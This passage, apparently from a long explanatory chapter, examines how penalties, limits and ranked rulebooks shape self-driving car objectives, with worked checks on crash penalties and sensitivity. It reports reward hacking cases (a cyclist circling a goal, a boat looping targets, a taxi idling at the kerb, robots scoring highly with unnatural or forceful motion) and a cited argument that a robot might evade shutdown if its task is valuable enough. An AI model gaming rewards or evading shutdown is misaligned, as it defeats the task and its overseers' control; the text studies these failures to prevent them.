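Another experiment by Ramirez and colleagues shows a larger loss. A simple classifier had to give one of two classes an average probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 penalty coefficients from 0 to 100. The 14 smallest left the average between 50% and 54%, and the other six raised it to 75% or more. Of those six, the one that came closest to 70% classified 74% of the examples correctly, compared with 84% for the method that used the limit. They concede that a finer search between 1 and 2.15 might well have found a coefficient that worked.

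They also argue that limits make companies more accountable than penalties do. If a company raises its limit on risk from 6 units to 7, anyone who reads the specification can see that it has relaxed the requirement. Lowering a penalty coefficient from 1.6 to 1.2 has a similar effect but looks like routine tuning. An inspector can also test whether risk stays within 6 units, whereas a coefficient doesn't commit the company to any particular level.

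Ramirez and colleagues accept that a penalty is often more natural for something people would prefer to have less of, especially if there is no clear threshold. They also accept that penalties are simpler to program and often good enough. Limits can be hard to enforce when a system learns from noisy samples, and a model that satisfies a limit on its training data may violate it on new data, although a penalty offers no better protection. They object, however, to using a fixed penalty for a requirement that is supposed to be non-negotiable.

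### A limit and the price behind it

The standard way to write a limit for a system that acts in many steps is as a constrained decision process. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) describes the goal as maximising the expected value of one main quantity while keeping the expected values of others within set bounds. If the limit of 6 units applies to expected risk, and the car is allowed to choose at random, it will mix the fast and slow plans as described above. A designer who wants the middle plan has to apply the limit to each plan separately.

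With three plans on a list, the car can delete those that break the limit and take the fastest of the rest. A system with millions of possible plans can't do this, so engineers often use a *Lagrange multiplier*, which is a price that adjusts itself. The price rises while the system exceeds the limit and falls while it is below it:

new price = old price + step size × (risk − limit), or zero if the result is negative

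The table applies this rule to the curve in the previous example, with a limit of 6 and a step size of 0.2. In each round, the car finds its best plan at the current penalty weight. The version that Ramirez and colleagues describe works on the same principle, but the system takes only one small step towards a better plan before the weight changes again.

| Round | Price | Risk chosen | Minutes | Over the limit by | Next price |
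|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 20.0 | 4 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 8 | 20.8 | 2 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 7 | 21.8 | 1 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 6.5 | 22.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 6.25 | 22.8 | 0.25 | 1.55 |

The excess halves each round, and the penalty weight approaches 1.6. If the designer had started with a weight of 2.4, the car would have chosen 4 units, and the weight would have fallen to 2.0 in the next round. The designer still picks a step size, but a poor one mostly slows the search. In the 70% experiment, Ramirez and colleagues reached the target with 15 of the 20 step sizes they tried.

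This simple rule fails on the three-plan example. The penalty weight rises while the car takes the fast plan. Once the weight passes 2, the car switches to the slow plan and the weight falls. With small steps, the car ends up taking the fast plan three times for every two times it takes the slow one, so it respects the limit on average but never settles on the middle plan. The cosine example behaves similarly. Ramirez and colleagues fixed it by damping the changes in the weight, which adds another number to tune. The system then found the correct setting at every limit they tested.

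Choosing the limit can be as contentious as choosing a price. The final multiplier is the price that the limit implies, so it helps to check the limit. Suppose one unit of risk is a one-in-a-million chance of an injury that the designer values at $1.5 million. A unit is then worth $1.50, or 3.75 minutes at 40 cents a minute. At that price, the optimum on this curve is only about 0.6 units of risk. A limit of 6 allows roughly ten times as much, so either the limit or the designer's prices must be wrong.

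Below the limit, the system ignores differences in risk. If one plan carries 6 units of risk and takes 32 minutes, and another carries 1 unit but takes five seconds longer, it picks the first. Keeping a penalty on risk as well fixes this, because the system then weighs risk when choosing among the plans that the limit allows.

A uniform limit can also waste time. Suppose that on one trip a seventh unit of risk would save 1.4 minutes, while on another the sixth unit saves only 0.1. Allowing 7 units on the first trip and 5 on the second would leave the total risk unchanged and save a net 1.3 minutes. A fixed penalty per unit of risk leads to such exchanges automatically, but a limit on each trip forbids them. Someone who thinks each person is entitled to a certain level of protection will consider the lost time worthwhile.

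Finally, there may be no plan that satisfies the limit. If a lorry blocks the road and a crash is unavoidable, the rule "never exceed 6 units" doesn't determine which crash the car should choose.

### Rulebooks

Strict rankings can handle that case, because they compare bad options with each other. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a system of ranked rules used for nuTonomy's self-driving cars. Each rule is a function that measures how badly the car breaks it. A speed-limit rule might count the seconds spent above 45 kilometres an hour, and a rule against hurting people might measure the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies. Under the second rule, a car that can't avoid a collision slows down as much as possible.

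A *rulebook* is a set of these rules with an order of priority, which doesn't have to rank every pair. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule it breaks more badly, it breaks a higher-ranked rule less badly. When the order does rank every pair, it becomes a strict ranking. The car then compares its plans on the top rule, keeps those that tie for best, compares those on the next rule, and so on.

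In one example, a car can't stop in time for an obstacle but can avoid it by crossing a double white line. Avoiding collisions ranks above staying within the line, so the car crosses it. Without the ranking, the designer would have to say how many metres over the line are as bad as a collision. Rules of equal rank still need weights. For a lane change near a junction, Censi and colleagues combined a penalty for changing lanes too late with a penalty for sharp turning, and the car's path depended on the relative weight of the two.

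The order of the rules can matter as much as the size of a penalty. Censi and colleagues simulated a car travelling at 9.5 metres a second when two vehicles appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in its lane and one in the opposite lane. A crash was unavoidable. When the rulebook treated all collisions alike, the car swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more room to brake. When collisions that were the car's fault ranked above collisions caused by others, it stayed in its lane and hit a vehicle that was driving the wrong way. The second rulebook made the car crash at a higher speed to avoid being at fault. A manufacturer might prefer that order, but the people in both vehicles probably would not.

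Censi and colleagues say that nuTonomy's software used about 15 rules, and they estimate that covering all the road rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in roughly a dozen priority groups. Their example ranking puts human safety at the top and comfort and progress at the bottom. They consider everything in between open to debate and want public regulation to settle the priorities that concern safety and liability. A single order may not be enough, and *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for self-driving cars, offers its own ordering of rule groups only as a baseline because different driving situations call for different priorities.

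### Why "safety first" keeps the car parked

As in the opening example, a car that puts safety strictly first will stay parked if it can. Shakerinava and colleagues state this priority as an axiom they call Safety First, under which any gamble with some chance of the unsafe outcome, however small, is worse than any option with no such chance. An objective with this property has no indifference point. A designer using the standard gamble could raise the probability of a safe arrival to 99.9999% or beyond, and the certain delay would still rank higher. Shakerinava and colleagues point out that no single utility number can represent these preferences. The system needs two numbers, one for safety and one for everything else, and compares options on the second only when they tie on the first.

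Ties on safety are rare when the car measures risk precisely. The car will choose a route with a risk of 1.0000000 in a million over one with a risk of 1.0000001 in a million, even if the second route is an hour shorter. Travel time therefore almost never affects the choice, although it is on the list of rules.

A very large penalty has nearly the same effect as a strict ranking. Suppose the passenger values the trip at $30, and plan A from the earlier example costs $12 in time and $2 in wear, with a one-in-a-million chance of injury. That leaves $16, so the car stays parked if the price of an injury exceeds $16 million. At a price of $1 billion, it drives only if the trip is worth more than $1,014. The practical difference is that a car with this penalty would still take somebody to hospital in an emergency.

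No taxi company ranks safety strictly above every other goal. In *Safety Is Not Their First Priority*, the safety engineer Koopman notes that few customers would pay $1,000 for a robotaxi ride that is marginally safer than a $20 ride with a human driver. Koopman proposes that companies always meet a baseline of safety requirements agreed with everyone affected, beyond which they can trade extra safety against other goals.

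Philosophers have the same trouble with absolute duties. *Absolutist AI* (2023) observes that a duty to avoid killing doesn't specify how much risk of killing is permissible. A duty that covers only acts certain to kill allows reckless driving, while one that covers any risk of killing forbids ordinary driving.

The usual remedy is a threshold. Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, gives each rule a measure of risk and an acceptable level:

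violation = measured risk − acceptable level, or zero if the result is negative

All plans below the acceptable level tie at zero, so lower-ranked rules can decide between them. In Wongpiromsarn's example, a car is travelling at 15 metres a second towards pedestrians walking along the pavement. Avoiding a collision ranks first, staying in lane second, and traffic flow and comfort last. Braking makes a collision less severe, as measured by the square of the speed at impact, but pedestrians may take it as a signal to cross.

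| Plan | Chance that a pedestrian steps out | Severity if one does | Expected severity | When the car picks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 0.1% | 225 | 0.225 | A 0.1% chance of a collision is acceptable |
| Slow gently | 1% | 175 | 1.75 | The worst possible collision may reach 175 but not 225, and the car must stay in lane |
| Brake to a stop | 2% | 0 | 0 | A 0.1% chance is too high, and the car must stay in lane |
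| Keep speed, move over by 1 metre | 0.1% | 0 | 0 | A 0.1% chance is too high, but leaving the lane by 1 metre is acceptable |

Even when the order of the rules is fixed as "pedestrians before passengers", each plan in this example is best under some choice of risk measure and threshold, so those choices determine what the car does. Some choices are much worse than others. Judging a plan by its worst possible collision can lead the car to slow gently, which makes a collision ten times as likely as it would be if the car kept its speed, and raises the expected severity almost eightfold.

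*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) relaxes strict ranking by adding a tolerance margin. Suppose three actions have expected violations of 0, 0.2 and 1, and rewards of 10, 15 and 20. A strict ranking picks the first action. With a margin of 0.3, the system treats the first two as equally acceptable and picks the second for its higher reward. In Alcaraz's tests, a simulated taxi with a margin of one violation took a short cut across a pavement, while a taxi with no margin stayed off it.

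### Should breaking a rule carry a penalty at all?

Alcaraz argues that designers should not treat norm violations as penalties, or trade them off against reward in any other way. If reward has no upper bound, a large enough reward may make breaking a norm worthwhile, whatever the penalty. The proposed system therefore learns two estimates for each action, one of future violations and one of future reward, and uses the reward estimate only to choose among the actions with the fewest estimated violations.

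In Alcaraz's taxi example, stopping in the road to pick up a customer has an expected reward of 100 but breaks a rule. Driving to a nearby parking space at 70 kilometres an hour has an expected reward of 80 but breaks the speed limit. Driving there at 50 kilometres an hour has a reward of 60, driving there at 30 kilometres an hour has a reward of 40, and neither breaks a rule. A strict ranking removes the two options that break rules, then picks 50 kilometres an hour, which has the higher reward of the remaining two. This is a sensible answer because obeying the rules is entirely within the taxi's control and two of its options tie at zero violations.

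Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, make a similar argument about robots that people need to be able to switch off. If a robot's objective adds the value of obeying a shutdown instruction to the value of its task, a valuable enough task will justify evading the instruction. They therefore give the instruction strict priority over the task.

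A large enough reward can outweigh any fixed penalty if rewards are unbounded, but many rewards have a known maximum. In the taxi example, any penalty above 40 makes the legal option best. If no trip is ever worth more than $1,000, a penalty of $1,001 rules out every certain violation. Uncertain violations are harder to rule out. To stop the car from accepting an extra one-in-a-million chance of a violation for a gain of up to $1,000, the penalty would have to exceed $1 billion, which is enough to keep the car parked on most days. A penalty that no reward can outweigh therefore has the same fault as a strict ranking.

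To save time, engineers often imitate a ranking with weights that differ by large factors, such as 100 for safety, 10 for traffic law and 1 for comfort. Following the ranking exactly means solving one optimisation for each level and another for performance, and the car has to replan between 10 and 100 times a second. *Weight Certificates for Convex Multi-Objective MPC* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026) shows that each weight needs to be larger than the car's gain from breaking that rule a little more, which large factors between the levels don't guarantee. In the paper's simulations with 25 driving rules, the calibrated weights were nearly equal across the three levels in nine of the eleven types of situation where calibration was possible. Where the analysis gave a minimum weight for comfort, it was about 89. The usual scheme had set it at 10, which was too low to stop the car from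 sacrificing comfort for performance, although the scheme's weight on safety was ample.

The shape of the penalty also matters. Suppose each kilometre an hour above the speed limit saves 0.1 minutes. If the penalty is 0.2 minutes for each kilometre an hour of excess, the car never speeds. If the penalty in minutes is the square of the excess, the penalty for very slight speeding is smaller than the time saved, so the car drives 0.05 kilometres an hour over the limit. Multiplying the squared penalty by ten reduces this to 0.005, but no finite weight reduces it to zero. An excess that small is harmless when driving, but in other cases a designer may need the rule to hold exactly.

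Even correct weights may need to change as the situation changes. In driving simulations by Hajieghrary and colleagues, no single set of weights reproduced the ranking at every sampled moment of a drive, and a typical set that worked at one moment failed at the next. They suggest using weights most of the time while a monitor checks the results, and solving the ranking in full when the monitor finds a problem. The monitor they tested caught only some of the failures. Their theory also assumes convex problems, so driving has to be simplified at every step to fit it.

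Multiplication can also stop good driving from making up for a crash. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) score simulated drives on comfort and lane-keeping, then multiply the result by zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or fails to reach its goal. This suits a test in which the drive ends at the first collision. As an objective for a car that keeps driving, it would have the faults that Alcaraz identifies in multiplying rewards by zero: two violations would count no worse than one, and a car with a negative score could improve it by breaking a rule.

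### Leaving the weights until later

A designer who can't decide on the weights can train a system to work with many combinations of them. Distelzweig and colleagues did this to create varied traffic for their simulator. At the start of each training drive, every simulated car received ten randomly chosen weights. These set the car's reward and were also an input to its neural network, so the network learned how to drive under each combination. After training, the researchers could make the same network drive aggressively, normally or cautiously by changing the weights.

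This removes much of the work of searching. The seven training runs in the digit experiment would become seven settings of one trained system. However, the system would still minimise a weighted total at each setting, so training it on every penalty weight from 0 to 100 would teach it to take the slow plan or the fast plan, never the middle one. To get the middle plan, the designer would need to include limits or rising penalties among the inputs. The network's behaviour is also unreliable for weights outside the range used in training.

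Setting the weights at the time of use again raises the question of whose weights count, because a passenger in a hurry might choose "aggressive" and put cyclists at risk. Caution can affect other people too. Distelzweig and colleagues compared five driving systems, and all of them scored lower among cautious cars than among aggressive ones, perhaps because hesitant cars block the way.

Alcaraz's design suggests how to restrict such settings. It lets an operator switch certain norms on or off after training but keeps the most sensitive norms outside the operator's control. A taxi company could let passengers adjust only the weights that affect them.

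### Which form suits which side effect

Ramirez and colleagues recommend penalties for preferences and limits for requirements. For the car crossing town, this means giving fuel, wear, travel time and most discomfort a fixed penalty per unit. There is no natural point at which scraped wheels become unacceptable, and a little more wear is only a little worse. It is also enough to control these quantities on average, so it doesn't matter that fixed penalties can never select some compromises.

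A limit is better when an outsider needs to check the result, or when something physically fails beyond a certain point. For example, a regulator could set a ceiling on risk to pedestrians, as in Koopman's baseline, and the car's objective could still penalise risk below that ceiling. A limit also suits battery charge, because a car that runs out of power halfway has failed however much time it saved.

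Strict ranking works for rules that the car can nearly always obey in full, such as stopping at red lights or accepting an instruction to shut down. Several plans will then tie at zero violations, and the car can choose among them by speed and comfort. Strict ranking also lets the car choose a plan when every option breaks some rule.

In the hardest case, described earlier, the car's brakes fail and, at a fixed price per death, it hits a pedestrian to avoid $20 million of damage to a substation. Ranking human safety strictly above property would make it hit the substation instead, but would also make it destroy the substation to avoid a one-in-a-million risk of killing somebody. The designer could apply the ranking only when the chance of killing somebody is above a threshold, such as 1 in 1,000. *Absolutist AI* criticises such rules because, above the threshold, they require the smaller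 risk at any cost. The car would do $20 million of damage to reduce a risk of death from 1.3 in 1,000 to 1.1 in 1,000, which amounts to $100 billion for each death prevented.

A price that rises with the danger to any one person avoids that jump. It could equal the official value for risks of a few in a million and exceed $20 million per expected death when a death is almost certain. The car would then spare the pedestrian and still drive across town on an ordinary day. The designer would have to decide how quickly the price should rise, and the wage studies behind the official value contain no evidence on this.

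## Checking the numbers before anything is optimised

By now the designer has an objective, with a penalty for each listed side effect and perhaps some limits or a ranking. Training a car on it can take weeks, and if the car then drives badly, the cause may be hard to find. The designer can find some mistakes beforehand with pencil and paper. Knox and colleagues devised eight checks for objectives, including the tests for missing and double-counted attributes described earlier. Two of the others are especially useful because they need only the total scores of a few imagined trips.

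### Pairs of outcomes that nobody disputes

People find it hard to score a whole drive, but they can often say at once which of two drives is better. The designer writes down pairs of outcomes where everyone affected would agree which is better, calculates the objective's total for each outcome, and checks that the better one scores higher. If any pair fails this check, the objective is flawed, but it may still be flawed if every pair passes, because the list may not include a pair that would reveal the problem.

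Knox and colleagues compare a car that stays parked with a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Nearly everyone would prefer the parked car.

Checking the weights takes a few minutes of arithmetic. The car in the original CARLA experiments earned 1 point for each metre of progress and 0.05 for each kilometre an hour of added speed, and it lost 2 for moving fully into the opposite lane. Damage, which Knox and colleagues take to run from 0 to 1, had a weight of 0.00002, so wrecking the car lowered the score only as much as losing a fiftieth of a millimetre of progress. Suppose a one-kilometre trip ends halfway, with a crash in the opposite lane at 60 kilometres an hour. The car earns 500 + 3 − 2 = 501 points, less a negligible deduction for damage, while a parked car earns 0.

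Software can help find revealing cases. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) describes a method that proposes test roads on which a designer's weights might go wrong. In simulated trials, it led to better objectives than choosing roads at random or picking the ones that looked hardest. One of the useful roads had only two other vehicles on it, and the car crashed there. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) uses the comparison of pairs to score how well an objective's ranking agrees with a person's. It warns that the score can mislead if the stated preferences don't reflect what the person really believes. This is a serious worry because people's answers depend so much on how the question is worded.

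### How many crashes the objective allows

An objective can rank a parked car above a certain crash and still favour driving when a crash is very likely. To find out how likely, the designer can use the standard gamble again, but this time calculate the indifference point from the objective instead of asking a person. Write G for the total score of a trip, and p for the probability that it succeeds. The indifference point is the p that solves

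G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

which gives

p = (G(parked) − G(crash)) ÷ (G(success) − G(crash))

If the car's chance of success is higher than this, driving scores above staying parked. A probability per trip is hard to judge, so Knox and colleagues convert it to a distance:

kilometres per collision = (p ÷ (1 − p) + 0.5) × length of the trip

Here p ÷ (1 − p) is the number of completed trips per crash, and 0.5 is the half trip before the crash. In their simplest example, a crash scores −10, parking −5 and success 10, so p is 0.25. Driving then scores above parking as long as the car completes more than one trip for every three crashes. If trips are a kilometre long, the break-even point is one collision every 0.83 kilometres.

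The table applies the formula to this example, two published objectives, and plan A from the running example. Isele's objective is the one for crossing junctions. LeTS-Drive (2019) trained a car to drive through crowds, with a crash penalty that rises with the square of the speed. The plan A figures are based on an assumed 10-kilometre trip that the passenger values at $30, and on injuries instead of collisions.

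| Objective | Trip length | Crash | Parked | Success | p | Kilometres per crash or injury |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest example | 1 km | −10 | −5 | 10 | 0.25 | 0.83 |
| Isele and colleagues | 0.02 km | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 | 0.835 | 0.11 |
| LeTS-Drive | 0.04 km | −2,342 | −120 | −31.4 | 0.962 | 1.02 |
| Plan A, in dollars | 10 km | −1,500,007 | 0 | 16 | 0.99999 | 940,000 |

(For LeTS-Drive, the working by Knox and colleagues prints the crash total as −515.71. That is a misprint, because their value of p follows from about −2,342.)

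Plan A's prices require nearly a million kilometres between injuries, and nobody had to adjust them to get a car moving.

### What the survey of driving research found

Knox and colleagues collected 19 papers on self-driving cars trained by reinforcement learning, published between 2017 and 2020. They examined ten closely, mostly with help from the researchers who wrote them, and could calculate the totals for nine. In the tenth, collisions appeared to be impossible.

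Seven of the nine objectives scored the crash above staying parked. One of the seven was for a racing video game, to which real-world safety standards don't apply. The other two, from Isele and LeTS-Drive, ranked the pair correctly, so they have meaningful indifference points.

For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated how far a drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States drives between collisions. They took the crash rate for that age group, the highest of any, and multiplied it by 37 to allow for a blood alcohol level of at least 0.08. None of the nine objectives required safer driving than this. LeTS-Drive's was the strictest, but under it driving would still score higher than parking for a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenager. The human figures cover only collisions reported to the police, while the objectives also penalise minor ones, but this difference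 is unlikely to explain a factor of 2,000.

The results also depend on assumptions about the trips, and Knox and colleagues invite readers to try others. For Isele's objective, they assumed that a parked car loses one point over a 20-second time limit. If a car that never sets off scores 0 instead, the result rises from 0.11 to 0.26 kilometres per collision. If the limit is 60 seconds, as it was at junctions with hidden traffic, the result falls to about 0.05. Both figures are far below the drunk teenager's roughly 2,000 kilometres, which would require a collision penalty of about 180,000 instead of 10. A designer can also start by choosing an acceptable crash rate and then solve for the penalty.

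An objective that fails these tests can still discourage some crashes. In the CARLA example, a completed trip scores 1,003, so crashing halfway still lowers the car's score by 502 points. The objective fails when safety requires giving up the trip or waiting a long time. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) describes a car whose path is blocked by an obstacle. If the objective penalises every moment of delay, the total penalty for waiting can exceed the collision penalty, and the car may then drive into the obstacle.

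### Would a realistic penalty stop the car from learning?

Researchers have a reason to keep collision penalties small. A car that learns by trial and error drives badly at first. With a realistic penalty, it may correctly learn that it isn't safe enough to drive, stay parked, and never get the practice it needs to improve.

Knox and colleagues reply that this confuses the objective with the method of training. How low the penalty must be to keep a learner moving depends on how well it currently drives, but the harm done by a crash does not. They suggest starting with a car that already drives reasonably well, or with a small penalty that is raised in stages to its true value. For example, the penalty for Isele's car could have started at 10 and risen to 180,000.

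The reply is right about what the objective should contain, but Knox and colleagues left it to future research to show that cars can learn well this way. A small crash penalty does no harm in a simulator, but it becomes dangerous if somebody uses the same objective to decide whether the car is ready for the road, or lets the car keep optimising it there.

### A 2025 objective with a separate limit on risk

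Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, trained a simulated car with an objective that gives 25 points for arriving. It takes away 10 for hitting another vehicle and 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. If these were the only terms and parking were worth 0, driving would score above parking whenever

25 × (1 − crash risk) > penalty × crash risk

This holds for any risk of hitting a vehicle below about 71%, and for any risk of hitting a pedestrian or cyclist below 62.5%.

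The points the car earns for driving make the objective even more lenient. The car gets up to 0.7 points per time step for driving at the desired speed and none for standing still. If each step lasts a tenth of a second, as in the simulator, 1.4 seconds at the desired speed offset the penalty for hitting a car, and 2.1 seconds offset the penalty for hitting a pedestrian. Ignoring smaller terms for progress and smoothness, a car that hits a pedestrian after five seconds at that speed scores 20 points more than a parked one. The objective therefore fails the pair test too.

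But Li and Okhrin supplemented the objective with a risk score, calculated from the probability and severity of possible collisions, with added penalties for spreading risk unequally and for the worst possible harm. The car had to keep the total below a limit of 0.6, 0.75 or 1.0, which they enforced with a self-adjusting penalty weight like the one in the previous section.

Li and Okhrin tested the cars on 75 scenarios from recorded traffic that they had kept out of training. Average risk to other people was 0.398 for a car trained without a risk term and 0.071 for their full system under the strictest limit. The car with no risk term crashed in two of the four situations they examined closely.

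Setting a limit did not guarantee that the car obeyed it. When trained with a limit of 1.0, two simplified versions of the system earned about as much reward as the full version but did not reliably stay within the limit. A designer who combines a lenient objective with a strict limit therefore has to test the two together, then check that the trained car obeys the limit. The limit also applies to a risk index, which nobody can convert directly into kilometres per collision.

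Reviews of the field give little sign that objectives have improved. Abouelazm and colleagues found that most of the papers they reviewed added the terms together without giving safety any priority. Many gave every collision the same penalty, whether it was a slow bump or hitting a pedestrian at speed. The only method they found for validating an objective was the set of checks by Knox and colleagues, some of which they consider impractical to do by hand for a task as complex as driving. Their evidence is only partly new, because their review includes several of the papers that Knox and colleagues examined, and they did not calculate indifference points. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) covers around 100 papers that use the CARLA simulator and still lists safety guarantees among the persistent challenges.

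### Paying for the means

Rewarding a car only for arriving teaches it poorly, because until it first reaches its destination it has no reward to learn from. This is one reason designers also reward good driving habits, a practice called *reward shaping*. It can speed up learning, but the system may find a way to collect the extra reward without doing the task.

In two well-known cases, a system collected rewards by going in circles. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for getting closer to a goal, and it learned to circle the goal indefinitely. In a boat-racing game, a system rewarded for hitting targets along the course kept hitting the same ones and never finished a lap.

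Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show that even a small misplaced reward can ruin the result. Their three-state model could describe a taxi. The taxi waits for a booking, which has a 1-in-15 chance of arriving each minute. It then spends a minute at the kerb collecting the passenger, which loses 1 point, and a minute completing the trip, which earns 20. A full cycle takes 17 minutes on average and earns a net 19 points, or about 1.12 a minute.

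Suppose the designer notices that good taxis spend time at the kerb, and so gives x points for each minute there instead of taking one away. A taxi that keeps delivering passengers now averages (20 + x) ÷ 17 points a minute, while a taxi that stays at the kerb for ever averages x. Staying scores higher once x is above 1.25, a sixteenth of the reward for a completed trip. The taxi's average under the correct objective then falls from 1.12 to −1 points a minute, the worst possible result.

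The model is this sensitive because the real goal has a high reward but the taxi can't reach it often, while the taxi can repeat the step before the goal without limit. Marklund and colleagues prove the result only for this model and leave a general theorem to future work, but these two features are easy to look for in a real task.

The problem can also affect penalties that a computer fits to people's choices. A passenger who prefers one slip road to another may care only that it leads to the airport. The usual fitting method assumes that people judge a stretch of driving by what happens during it, so it may treat the slip road as good in itself. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people compare single steps by where each one leads, this method rewards means as though they were ends. A system playing the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* had a similar problem. It had to climb a ladder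 on the way to a key, but the reward function it had learned from people gave points for being near the top, so it stayed on the top rung.

In a safe form of shaping, the designer gives every position a number, such as minus the distance left to the destination, and adds the change in that number to the car's score at each step. The car gains 100 points for moving 100 metres closer and loses 100 for moving 100 metres away, so driving in a circle gains it nothing. If early and late points count equally, every trip between the same two places gets the same total bonus, so the ranking of those trips doesn't change. Ng, Harada and Russell worked out the general version in 1999. Knox and colleagues recommend writing any shaping reward separately from the true objective and reporting both totals. None of the eight papers with shaping that they examined closely made that separation explicit.

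For other loopholes, they suggest a variation on the pair test. When a trained car does something odd, the designer imagines the same trip without the odd part and compares the totals. If the odd trip scores higher, the objective is probably encouraging the behaviour.

### Tuning until the car drives well

Most designers skip these calculations and adjust the weights until the trained system behaves as intended. All eight driving teams mentioned earlier did this. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) report in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* that 92% of 24 experts had used trial and error for their most recent objective. The resulting weights may suit only the training method the designer used, a fault known as *overfitting*.

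Booth and colleagues used a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. A simulated creature can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step. The true score is the number of steps out of 200 in which it isn't hungry. An objective assigns a number to each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Booth and colleagues trained creatures on 5,196 such objectives, ten times each, and ranked the objectives by the resulting true score.

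They then changed one training setting and repeated the process. In one case they changed the discount factor, which determines how much less a reward counts when it comes later. The correlations between the rankings were between 0.04 and 0.12. They would have been near 1 if the objectives that did well under one setting also did well under another. With one objective, the true score was roughly 90,000 at a discount factor of 0.8 and roughly 13,000 at 0.99. Changing the learning algorithm had a similar effect. Across 107 objectives and four algorithms, the highest correlation was 0.25.

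Booth and colleagues also gave 30 people classed as experts, most of them students, an hour to choose an objective, an algorithm and its settings for the same task. Of the 22 who tried several objectives and finished with one that worked in the easiest layouts, 15 had discarded an objective that did much better than their final one under at least one standard algorithm. For example, one participant's earlier objective scored 138,092 with one algorithm, and the one they submitted scored 1,031.

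Of the 30 participants, 53% submitted an objective whose best strategy was wrong in at least one layout. One gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for fed but thirsty, and 1 for fed and not thirsty. The best strategy under this objective is to drink for ever, although each number looks sensible alone. A creature that stays at the water collects 0.3 at every step, while one that walks to the food may get thirsty on the way and lose a point a step. Most participants chose their numbers by judging how good each state was, and only 30% mentioned how the points would add up. The pair test would have caught the mistake, because it compares the totals for a whole game.

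Booth and colleagues studied only the toy grid task, so the size of the effect in driving is unknown. Still, a designer should be suspicious of weights justified only by one successful training run.

Language models can now do the tuning. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which a model writes several objectives, trains a simulated robot on each, keeps the best and revises it. In one round on a button-pressing task, robots trained on eight different objectives had success rates ranging from 0% to 89%. The paper suggests that later rounds bring smaller gains because the model is mainly adjusting the weights in a sum, as human designers do.

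High scores did not always mean good behaviour. A robot that did well at scratching a patient's itch at one point pressed on the simulated arm with a force of over 3 kilonewtons, about the weight of 300 kilograms. Of 67 trained policies for humanoid robots, nine earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward for walking or crawling, and the human raters judged all nine unnatural. Simple programs that hopped backwards or rocked in place earned similar scores. There were only two raters, both among the paper's authors, but the force measurement doesn't rely on their judgement. Checking the score used to pick the winner matters more when the search is faster, because the search will find more ways to score highly.

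Knox and colleagues accept two uses of trial and error. A designer may tune a separate shaping reward, which is only a training aid. The designer may also change the objective if watching the car has revealed something about which outcomes people want. For example, seeing passengers grip their seats could show the designer that the objective should include comfort. But a bad training run is not a reason to double the collision penalty, because the harm done by a crash hasn't changed.

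### Where the chosen plan flips

Even well-founded prices are uncertain, so the designer should find out which of them matter. For each price, a *sensitivity check* finds the value at which the car would switch to another plan if the other prices stayed the same. With a weighted sum and two plans, the calculation is short:

change in price needed = gap between the two totals ÷ difference in the attribute

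The table applies this to plan A's ten-cent lead over plan B. It compares the switching points for time and injuries, given at the start, with the ranges that are plausible under the official guidance. It also adds a switching point for wear.

| Price | Value used | Car switches to plan B | Change needed | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One minute | $0.40 | Above $0.433 | +8% | $0.25 to $0.43 |
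| One injury | $1.5 million | Below $1.0 million | −33% | $0.8 million to $2.1 million |
| One dollar of wear | $1.00 | Below $0.90 | −10% | Close to $1.00 |

The penalty for an injury needs the largest change to flip the plan, but it is also the most uncertain, and its plausible range extends well past that point. The penalty for wear needs only a small change, but a garage bill would establish its value. Ranking the penalties by percentage change alone would therefore lead the designer to check wear before injury, which is the wrong order.

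Varying one price at a time can also make a choice look more secure than it is. The two plans tie if a minute is worth 4% more than the designer thought and injuries and wear each cost 4% less. The forecasts need varying too. Plan B adds an estimated 0.2 injuries per million trips, but if the true figure is below about 0.13, plan B is the better choice at the original prices.

The designer should then examine the plan the system would switch to at each flip. A near-tie between plans is harmless on a single trip only if the objective is roughly right. For example, the taxi's two strategies also tie when a minute at the kerb earns 1.25 points, but one of them never delivers a passenger. If a small change in a penalty or reward would replace a slightly slower route with a crash or an abandoned passenger, setting that number more precisely is not enough protection. The designer should add a limit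 or remove the reward that makes the bad plan attractive.

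## Side effects nobody thought to list

The checks above can show that a listed penalty is wrong, but they reveal an unlisted side effect only if one of the imagined trips causes it. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of a robot that kicks a credit card under the fridge while crossing a room, because nobody thought to penalise kicking credit cards. A car crossing town can disturb far more things than anyone could list. Researchers have tried penalising change in general, treating the written objective as evidence of what its designer meant, asking people about doubtful effects, and revising the objective while the system runs.

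### Penalising change in general

An *impact penalty* is a charge for changing the world, whatever the change happens to be. The objective becomes

task score − weight × distance between the actual state and a baseline state

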